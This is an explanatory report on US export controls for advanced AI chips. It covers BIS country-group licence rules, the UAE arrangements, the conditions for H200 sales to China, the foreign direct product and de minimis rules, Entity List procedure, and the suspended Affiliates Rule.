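BIS kept two parts of the old framework, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, for companies that develop and make chips. The other is the worldwide scope of a rule that brings certain foreign-made chips under US law.

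The restored requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 changed little in practice, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had kept enforcing it for those countries. The larger change was extending the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will divert chips to others. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. In the rule, BIS also warns governments that tolerate evasion to expect consequences, which could include restrictions on their own exports to the United States.

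A sale to one of the five countries needs no licence under this requirement if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports on it. Gayed says these reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

The following table applies these tests to an H200 server, leaving aside the controls on particular end uses and listed companies.

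| Buyer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Chinese company in China | Yes |

Two identical data centres in Johor can now face different rules if one belongs to Microsoft and the other to a Malaysian company. BIS presumably trusts American parent companies more, and it can punish them more easily. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, which Gayed, writing for investors, welcomes. A Malaysian operator that has never broken a rule has reason to object, since it now needs a licence for chips that its American competitor can order without one.

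The five-country requirement also revives the AI Diffusion Rule's premise that friendly countries are possible routes to China. The new requirement covers far fewer countries and sets no national quotas, so it is easier for most governments to accept, but smugglers can move to a country outside the five. BIS can add countries to counter this, but only after it notices that smuggling has moved.

### The United Arab Emirates

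On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. Countries in A:5 are normally exempt from the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS wrote a special provision that keeps the requirement for the Emirates unless the buyer is approved.

- Government agencies, including the armed forces, are approved. State-owned companies are not covered by this approval.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are approved: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
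- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, are approved until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. None of these approvals overrides the controls on end uses and end users.

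BIS gave several reasons for treating the Emirates differently from Singapore, which is also a trading hub. It said that the Emirates have a strong export control system and that a BIS officer stationed there works with local authorities to stop diversion. It also cited military cooperation, a May 2025 agreement on AI, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Only the first two reasons bear directly on whether chips will end up in China. The others suggest that access to chips has also become part of a wider diplomatic bargain.

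### Selling the H200 to China

The rule of 15 January 2026 opened a narrow route for exporting AI chips to China itself. A chip must stay under the rule's limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second), and it must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
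| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit lies less than 1 percent above the MI325X. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation and is well over both limits.

The route covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad under this rule. A company in Beijing could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre there than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This looks odd if the aim is to limit Chinese access to computing power, although offshore data centres would give Chinese companies additional land and electricity as well as chips.

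**Volume.** The exporter must show that total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the amount it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. The cap is stated in number of products in BIS's introduction to the rule and in TPP in the regulation itself, but the two give the same result for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and so an allowance of zero, which discourages the kind of redesign that got around the first chip rule.

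**US supply.** The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that producing the chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The second condition is hard to meet when supply is tight, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, and capacity used for one could often have been used for the other. A strict reading might allow little more than sales from existing stock.

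Before every shipment, an independent laboratory must test the chips to confirm that they perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample that it chooses itself. These tests should detect a chip that is more powerful than the exporter claims, but they can't show who will use it.

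**Customer checks.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and describe the physical security at the site. If the Chinese buyer will rent out computing power, it must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The rules also limit passing on models trained with the chips.

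The last group of conditions seems the weakest. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but a US exporter learns about a Chinese data centre's customers mainly from the data centre itself. By contrast, the volume cap is based largely on sales records the exporter already has.

### What China has bought

The Chinese government has also been an obstacle to sales. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and in July Nvidia said that Washington would license it again. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

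H200 sales to China also started slowly. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch. In late February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Six weeks is too short to judge the rule, but in that time a US licence did not guarantee a sale. Beijing wants Chinese companies to have good chips, but also to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

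### Can the government charge for permission?

In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring this. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States.

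BIS did not mention any payment in its January rule. But on 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, the President imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres and for several other domestic uses. H200s bound for China are subject to the tariff because they are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before Nvidia can export them under the new policy.

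A direct share of revenue faces two main legal objections. First, the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. A defender could reply that a share of later sales is not an application fee, or that the companies agreed to it voluntarily. But if a company can get a licence only by promising to pay, the payment is closely connected with the decision on its application.

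Second, the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this to a harbour charge on exports. The Court held that the charge was a tax, not a user fee as the government claimed, because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbour. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same weakness, since a licence for $1 billion of chips does not cost BIS a thousand times as much to process as one for $1 million.

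The tariff is easier to defend because it is formally a tax on imports and rests on a different statute. An opponent could still argue that it works as an export tax, since its exemptions mean it falls largely on chips bound for other countries. A court may never decide the question, because the companies with the most obvious right to sue are the ones that gain access to the Chinese market by paying.

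Even a lawful charge would be hard to reconcile with the reasons for the controls. If H200s in China threaten US national security, a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that threat. If they do not, it is unclear why exporters should need a licence for them. The best answer is probably that the risk is moderate and the government wants some compensation for accepting it, but Congress did not authorise export controls to raise revenue.

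## How does US law reach chips made outside the United States?

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Many go to a server factory and then to a data centre in a third country without entering the United States. US export law can still apply to them because of the US technology used to make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out which items the EAR cover in part 734. The EAR cover everything inside the United States, including items in transit between two foreign countries, and all US-origin items wherever they are. They also cover some foreign-made items, under either the de minimis rule, which depends on how much controlled US content the item contains, or the foreign direct product (FDP) rules, which depend on how the manufacturer made it.

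### The de minimis rule

A foreign manufacturer can use some American parts without bringing its product under US law. For most destinations, controlled US content can make up to 25 percent of the product's value. The limit is 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include North Korea and Cuba.

Only controlled content counts towards a product's de minimis percentage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content, with some exceptions, as US-origin items that would need a licence or licence exception to go to the finished product's destination. The same product can therefore have different percentages for different countries.

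Suppose a Japanese company sells a $200,000 inspection machine containing a $40,000 US sensor that needs a licence for China and $30,000 of ordinary US parts that do not. If the machine is going to North Korea, all the US parts count because the country is under a near-total embargo.

| Case | Controlled US content | Share of value | Limit | Subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to China | $40,000 | 20% | 25% | No |
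| Sale to China, with a $60,000 sensor | $60,000 | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| Sale to North Korea | $70,000 | 35% | 10% | Yes |

The company must use fair market prices, so it can't reduce the percentage by having an American affiliate sell it the sensor cheaply.

This rule misses many chips made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not count technology used to design or produce a product as part of the product's content. A chip designed in China and made in Taiwan may therefore have no US content, even if the designer used American software and the foundry used American machines.

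For some products the limit is zero. One listed US chip is enough to bring certain foreign chipmaking machines under the EAR if they are going to Macau or a D:5 country. The limit is also zero for foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule lowers the limit to zero for US-origin AI chips inside foreign-made products when someone in the supply chain knows that the products will go to a data centre covered by the rule's new restrictions on remote access.

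### A two-part test

The FDP rules cover foreign products that may contain no American parts. Each version has two parts, and an item must meet both.

**Product scope** concerns how the item was made. An item qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, meaning that it was produced using that technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Chips from a Taiwanese factory full of Dutch and Japanese machines can therefore qualify because one essential etching machine is based on US technology, wherever that machine was built.

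**Destination or end-user scope** concerns where the item is going, who is involved or what they will use it for. It usually depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable.

An item that meets both parts is subject to the EAR, but the seller must still check whether the sale needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) moved the versions of the rule into one section of the regulations in February 2022. One older version applies only to products that BIS controls for national security reasons and that are going to certain countries. The versions BIS has written since 2020 are much broader.

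### Huawei in 2020

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the listing restricted only items already subject to the EAR, so TSMC could keep making chips to Huawei's designs in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS wrote an FDP rule to stop this. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so BIS broadened the rule that August.

The current version covers any foreign-made items, even ordinary ones or unfinished wafers, whose production relied on specified US technology for electronics, computers or telecommunications. It applies if the seller knows that Huawei or one of its listed affiliates is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into equipment that one of them makes, buys or orders. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, in September 2020.

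### AI chips and supercomputers

In October 2022 BIS extended the Huawei approach to other Chinese organisations. *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes them as allegedly involved in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. BIS also added two versions of the foreign direct product rule that do not depend on a listed company.

The advanced computing version covers AI chips, the computers that contain them and related technology, if their production relied on specified US technology. It also covers the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea, because BIS lists that memory under 3A090. The destination scope at first covered only China. BIS later added more countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule made the scope worldwide in January 2025.

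BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. An H200 shipped from Taiwan to Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, although a German buyer normally needs no licence. If the buyer later resells it to a company in China, that sale is a reexport and needs a licence.

The supercomputer version covers almost any foreign item made with specified US technology if the seller knows that someone will use it to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

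### Chipmaking equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added two versions in December 2024 to make it harder for certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips. The first covers listed advanced machines going to Macau or a D:5 country. The second covers a wider range of equipment, including less advanced machines, going to certain companies on the Entity List. The current text also applies the second version to any factory in Macau or a D:5 country that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

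Both versions also cover a machine that contains a chip from a factory with essential US equipment. A single Taiwanese microcontroller could bring a South Korean machine within the product scope. Most chip factories use American equipment, so few modern machines would fail this part of the test.

The AI Diffusion Rule applied the same idea to AI models, treating computers with controlled chips as the plant and the model's weights as the product. In November 2026 BIS removed the control-list entry that this version depended on.

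### What the Entity List footnotes do

Some Entity List entries have a numbered footnote in the licence requirement column. An entry without a footnote restricts only items already subject to the EAR. A footnote also applies one of the FDP rules to the company, so foreign-made items can become subject to the EAR because the company is involved.

| Footnote | Who has it | Foreign-made items covered |
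|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Almost anything made with specified US electronics, computer or telecommunications technology |
| 3 | Russian and Belarusian military users and their suppliers | Almost anything made with listed US technology or software of any kind |
| 4 | Chinese organisations linked to supercomputing and advanced computing | As for footnote 1, plus items made with certain US encryption technology |
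| 5 | Companies linked to advanced chipmaking in China | Specified chipmaking equipment |

The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended until January 2027, would extend these footnotes to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. Until then, a sale to an unlisted subsidiary may still fall under a footnote if the seller knows the subsidiary is buying for its listed parent.

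### An example from start to finish

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip for data centres that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 600 square millimetres. A trading company in Singapore orders it from a Taiwanese foundry, which uses American machines. The chips will go to the designer's data centre in Shenzhen.

1. **The design file.** The advanced computing version also covers technology that a Chinese company develops for producing a chip. If the designer used specified US software, the file itself may be subject to the EAR, and sending it to Taiwan may need a licence.
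2. **US content.** The chip contains no American parts, so its controlled US content is zero and the de minimis rule does not apply.
3. **Product scope.** The chip's TPP is 400 × 16 = 6,400. This is over 4,800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a. The foundry's American machines are essential to production, so the chip meets the product scope.
4. **Destination scope.** The advanced computing version applies worldwide, so the chip meets this part too and is subject to the EAR.
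5. **The licence.** If the foundry knows that the chips are going to Shenzhen, this is an export to China, whatever address is on the invoice. It needs a licence, and BIS reviews such shipments from third countries with a presumption of denial.
6. **The middleman.** Suppose the trader hides the Chinese designer and claims that the chip is a slow processor for customers in Singapore. The foundry must still presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, unless it can use one of the permitted ways to show otherwise. A shipment of 3A090.a chips to this trader in Singapore would itself need a licence.

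The middleman matters more if the product is ordinary. For example, a simple power-control chip made on an older production line is far below the 3A090 limits, so the advanced computing version does not apply. If the real buyer is Huawei and the foundry knows it, footnote 1 brings the chip under the EAR. If the foundry has no reason to suspect Huawei, the chip does not meet the end-user scope. If the buyer is on the Entity List without a footnote, the chip would normally stay outside US law, even though an American-made equivalent would need a licence.

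BIS offers an optional model certificate that suppliers can use to warn customers that a product may come under one of the FDP rules. A company that receives one must still make its own checks.

### Is this overreach?

Governments normally regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own nationals. When a Taiwanese company sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer, the sale involves neither US territory nor a US national, so critics say Taiwan or China should regulate it rather than the United States.

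The same dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment, some of it based on US technology, for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to fulfil its contract despite the US ban, and Washington lifted the measures that November. Companies can still face conflicting demands, because complying with the EAR does not excuse them from obeying foreign law, or vice versa.

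Critics also warn that the rules encourage foreign companies to stop using American technology. The de minimis rule makes this fairly easy, since the Japanese company in the earlier example could avoid US control by cutting its controlled content from 30 percent to 20. In the 2000s, European manufacturers sold satellites advertised as free of parts covered by US arms export rules.

The FDP rules are harder to avoid. A South Korean toolmaker gains little by replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one if the Taiwanese factory also uses American machines. To avoid the rules, it would need a supply chain that uses no US tools at any essential step. Few companies can find one today, but broader rules give countries more reason to build one, and China has the strongest reason.

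The US government replies that it is controlling the use of its own technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November 2026 rule as a way to stop foreign actors from using computing power "based on U.S. technology" to threaten US security. Foreign companies choose to buy American tools and software, so they can expect conditions on how they use them. Without the FDP rules, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip from the United States could order a similar one from Taiwan, and the controls would achieve little.

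This reply is convincing for an Nvidia chip designed in California. It is weaker for a South Korean machine whose only American connection is the equipment used to make one of its chips. There the rule depends more on American bargaining power than on a clear connection to the United States. TSMC gave up Huawei's business because it could not run its factories without American equipment.

Other countries can use the same method against the US, which has long used it itself. In October 2025 China announced a licence requirement for some foreign-made products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It suspended the measure the next month during a trade truce.

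### Countries with equivalent controls

BIS reduces the conflict with some allies by exempting equipment that they control themselves. For certain lithography machines used to make advanced chips, the zero limit on US content does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has it on its own control list. Japan added such machines to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The usual 25 percent limit then applies to a Dutch machine going to China, so if its controlled US content is below that, ASML needs a Dutch government licence but not one from BIS under this rule.

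The December 2024 equipment rules also exempt more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. A South Korean toolmaker may therefore need US permission for a sale to China when its Japanese competitor needs only Japanese permission. The exemption gives governments a reason to adopt controls similar to those of the United States, because doing so can let them keep control of their own companies' exports.

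## How is a company put on the Entity List, and what follows?

A committee of US government departments adds a company to the Entity List by majority vote. The company gets no hearing and usually no warning. Once BIS publishes the name, exporters usually need a licence to send the company even ordinary products.

### The legal standard

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the list in February 1997 because of concerns about nuclear proliferation. It later widened the grounds for listing and stated explicitly that listed parties could ask for removal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). To list a party, officials now need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

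Listing a company requires much less evidence than convicting it of a crime. Officials must be able to point to particular facts, but they don't have to prove that the company broke a law, and they can keep the evidence classified. A risk of future conduct is enough. On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI, and six other companies because of a significant risk that they would become involved in diverting AI chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations were still under way when BIS acted.

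### The vote

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure.

1. Any member department can propose a company to the chair.
2. The chair circulates the proposal, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all the members agree to wait.
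3. A majority is enough to add the company. Unless the regulations already settle the terms, the committee also decides which products will need a licence and how BIS will review applications.
4. A department that disagrees with the result can take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.
5. The final decision counts as clearance from every department, and BIS drafts the amendment to the list.

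If all five departments vote, three votes are enough to add a company to the Entity List. Removing a company or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote, so one objection blocks either step unless another department appeals to a higher level.

### What an entry restricts

An entry gives the company's name, aliases and addresses, the products that need a licence, and the policy for reviewing licence applications. For most listed AI companies, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, even an American-made cable. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows almost no licence exceptions for listed companies, but it exempts certain releases of technology for setting technical standards so that engineers from American and listed companies can still develop them together.

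The licence requirement applies if the listed company is the buyer, a middleman, the recipient or the end user. An American firm that sells to an unlisted university through a listed distributor therefore needs a licence. The requirement does not apply when the listed company is the seller, so Americans can generally buy from it. But they need a licence to send it a design file for the order or to return a faulty product for repair. A listing does not freeze the company's assets.

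The review policy can matter as much as the listing. When BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial for equipment needed only for the most advanced chips and case-by-case review for everything else. According to figures Congress released in October 2021, BIS approved more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, granting licences worth nearly $42 billion. In the same period it approved about $61 billion of licences for Huawei's suppliers. Suppliers often ship less than a licence allows, so actual sales were probably lower, but neither company was cut off. For Megaspeed, by contrast, BIS has set a presumption of denial for all items.

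A listing can also have effects that US law does not require. An Entity List entry alone would not stop a Malaysian landlord from renting floor space to a listed company, but *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry had arranged for every data centre operator in the country to be advised not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and the other six firms.

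### Getting off the list

A listed company can request removal by writing to the committee's chair and giving its reasons. The departments vote on the request under the same 30-day limit, and their decision cannot be appealed within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ECRA also exempts these decisions from the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court. BIS has the committee review the list every year.

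Removal can be quick if a company can fix the problem. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of components. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that BIS allowed normal business to resume ten days after Arrow took action, and that one Chinese entity came off the list in November. A distributor can change how it screens its customers, but an AI company listed for working with the Chinese military or police would have to give up that work and then persuade every department that it had done so.

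### AI companies on the list

In October 2019 BIS listed 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese technology companies, citing human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The companies included SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial recognition, and iFlytek, which develops speech recognition. BIS said it would review license applications case by case for some safety equipment, such as explosives detectors, and set a presumption of denial for nearly everything else.

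Being on the Entity List did not shut these companies out of capital markets. SenseTime sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in December 2021, more than two years after it was added. Americans could have bought them if the Treasury had not put SenseTime on a separate investment list that month.

In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of large language models, and several of its subsidiaries. BIS said their AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It kept releasing models, and a year later it too sold shares in Hong Kong.

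In March 2025 BIS added six subsidiaries of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, to the Entity List for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. Five were in China and one in Taiwan. BIS had listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023. For the two years in between, an American supplier needed a licence to sell an ordinary part to the parent but not to the subsidiary that made the servers.

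### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

This gap came from the "legally distinct" standard. A listed company's entry covers its branches, even those that trade under another name, because they are legally part of the company. The entry does not cover subsidiaries, because they are separate legal persons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, replaced this standard from 29 September 2025. It extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together held a stake of at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. The Bureau borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's practice in financial sanctions.

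Suppose companies A and B are on the list and the companies below are not. The first two rows follow an example from BIS.

| Company | Owners | Restricted under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15%, unlisted investors 50% | Yes, because 35 + 15 = 50 |
| D | C 50%, unlisted investors 50% | Yes, because C is restricted |
| E | A 49%, unlisted investors 51% | No, but the exporter must look further |
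| F | A holds an unknown share | The exporter must settle the question, get a licence or find an exception |

If A's entry is stricter than B's, A's terms apply to C. The rule also covers company D, although A and B together have an indirect stake of only 25 percent in it (half of C's half). The rule treats C as if it were on the list itself, so C's 50 percent stake in D is enough.

The United States announced a pause on 30 October 2025, after trade talks with China, and BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November, six weeks after it took effect. Egan, Fisch and colleagues, in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, explain that China agreed in return to suspend its new controls on rare earths and related measures for the same year. They also note that the suspension covers affiliates of listed companies from every country, although the deal was only with China. For example,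 it also applies to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Russian company.

The rule was due to take effect again automatically in November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. China also extended by two months its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and of unreliable entity list measures on 11 (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026).

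### Is the ownership check worth its cost?

A listed company can set up a new subsidiary in days. To add it to the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must discover it, get a committee vote and publish another amendment. BIS said that it often had to add such companies one by one, and that listed companies could use new ones to deceive exporters. BIS sometimes lists an address that many shell companies share, but a new company can register somewhere else.

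The burden falls mainly on exporters. Under the old standard they could search a government list for the buyer's name, but the Affiliates Rule would also require them to trace the buyer's owners, and no official list would be complete. Liability is strict, so an exporter could face a penalty even if it had not known who owned the buyer. That risk is hard to manage where company registers are closed or the owners are private firms. BIS replied that exporters should already be doing these checks for Treasury sanctions, and that commercial services sell ownership data. Banks and large manufacturers probably do these checks already, but a small supplier of machine parts may never have traced a Chinese ownership chain.

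The official estimates leave most of this out. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications in a year, and it allows 29.7 minutes for each, or about 121 hours for the whole country. The larger burden would be checking the many buyers who turn out to have no listed owner, and those checks produce no application to count.

Companies can also work around a fixed threshold, as they can with the chip limits. A listed company can cut its stake to 49 percent or put shares in a friend's name. BIS anticipated this and treated a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign. It also asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high.

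The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters requirement already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries. It leaves a wider gap for products that BIS controls lightly, such as ordinary server parts or components for chipmaking machines. The rule seems worth having for those products, but BIS could make it much easier to follow by publishing a list of the affiliates it already knows about. BIS has said only that it may issue such guidance.

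### Three other lists

News reports often call several different US lists a "blacklist". A company can be on one without being on the others, and the consequences differ widely from list to list.

| List | Kept by | Ground for listing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Risk to national security or foreign policy | Licence needed for all or specified products |
| Military End-User List | BIS | The party is a military end user | Licence needed for a set group of products |
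| Unverified List | BIS | BIS could not complete a check on the party | No licence exceptions, and extra paperwork |
| Chinese military companies | Defense Department | Specified links to the Chinese state or military, and operations in the US | Limits on Defense Department purchases |

BIS first published the Military End-User List in December 2020. It names companies that officials have already found to be military end users, so that exporters don't have to work this out themselves. The licence requirement covers only certain products, so a listing is usually milder than one on the Entity List. The same committee votes on both lists, and the Affiliates Rule applied to both. In 2024 BIS proposed changes that could merge the two lists.

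BIS puts a company on the Unverified List when it cannot confirm, for reasons outside the US government's control, where goods have gone, often because a foreign government has not allowed an inspection. Listing does not imply misconduct. Exporters can still sell the company many products, but they can't use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from it for products that need no licence. BIS may later move a company to the Entity List, as it did in December 2022 with the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which it had put on the Unverified List that October. BIS left the Unverified List out of the Affiliates Rule because a failed inspection at one company is not evidence about its subsidiaries.

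The Defense Department must publish its list of Chinese military companies every year until the end of 2030. The June 2026 list includes Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, Inspur and CXMT, a large maker of memory chips (Federal Register, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, 2026). Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were among the companies newly added (Frontado, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, 2026).

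The 188 names on the Chinese Military Companies list are not all new, because they include companies such as Huawei and SMIC that were on the previous version. *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026) gives 188 as the total in its text but as the number added in its headline. The previous version, from January 2025, had 134 names, and the War Department removed ten of them. If it counted subsidiaries the same way both times, about 64 names were new.

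The published reasons are short. The department says Alibaba is affiliated with China's industry ministry and indirectly affiliated with the commission that manages the country's state-owned assets, but does not explain what either affiliation consists of. For several smaller companies, it cites the "Little Giant" label, which the Chinese government awards to promising specialised firms. Such evidence may meet the legal definition without showing that a company does any military work.

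The designation also has limited consequences. Jamison reports that it bars the department from contracting directly with listed companies from late June 2026, and from buying their products through third parties from 2027. It is not a sanction and does not create an export licence requirement. A listed company can ask for reconsideration, and it has more access to the courts than a company on the Entity List. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block its designation under an earlier version of the programme.

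Even so, China responded on 22 June 2026 by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. In Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson linked the measure to the Pentagon's additions.

### Approved but not published

The committee's rules set a deadline for voting but none for publishing the result. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List in 2025, and that the administration had not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. The companies included CXMT and DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer whose cheap models had startled American companies early that year. A State Department official told Reuters in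 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

In the same Reuters report, as retold in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a source said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS did not answer directly but said that it routinely used many tools, including the Entity List.

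In November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, calls this the first addition since October 2025. DeepSeek and CXMT were not among the seven, so both apparently remained unlisted at the end of the month. All seven companies were in Southeast Asia, although *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) identifies one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Investigators had opened their case in 2024, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, but BIS did not act until 17 months after that.

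A listing would affect DeepSeek less than the word "blacklist" suggests, because DeepSeek already needs a US licence to obtain advanced AI chips, and Americans could still use the models it gives away. But the licence requirement would extend to ordinary hardware and software, and BIS would probably stop considering H200 sales to DeepSeek case by case. The effect on CXMT could be greater, because a memory factory needs a steady supply of parts and materials, many of which are lightly controlled.

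Critics in both countries complain that the list has become a bargaining chip. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some American analysts have the opposite objection, that the government is not using export controls against threats they could reduce. The practice predates the current truce; in May 2019, a week after BIS announced Huawei's listing, President Trump said that Huawei could be part of a trade deal.

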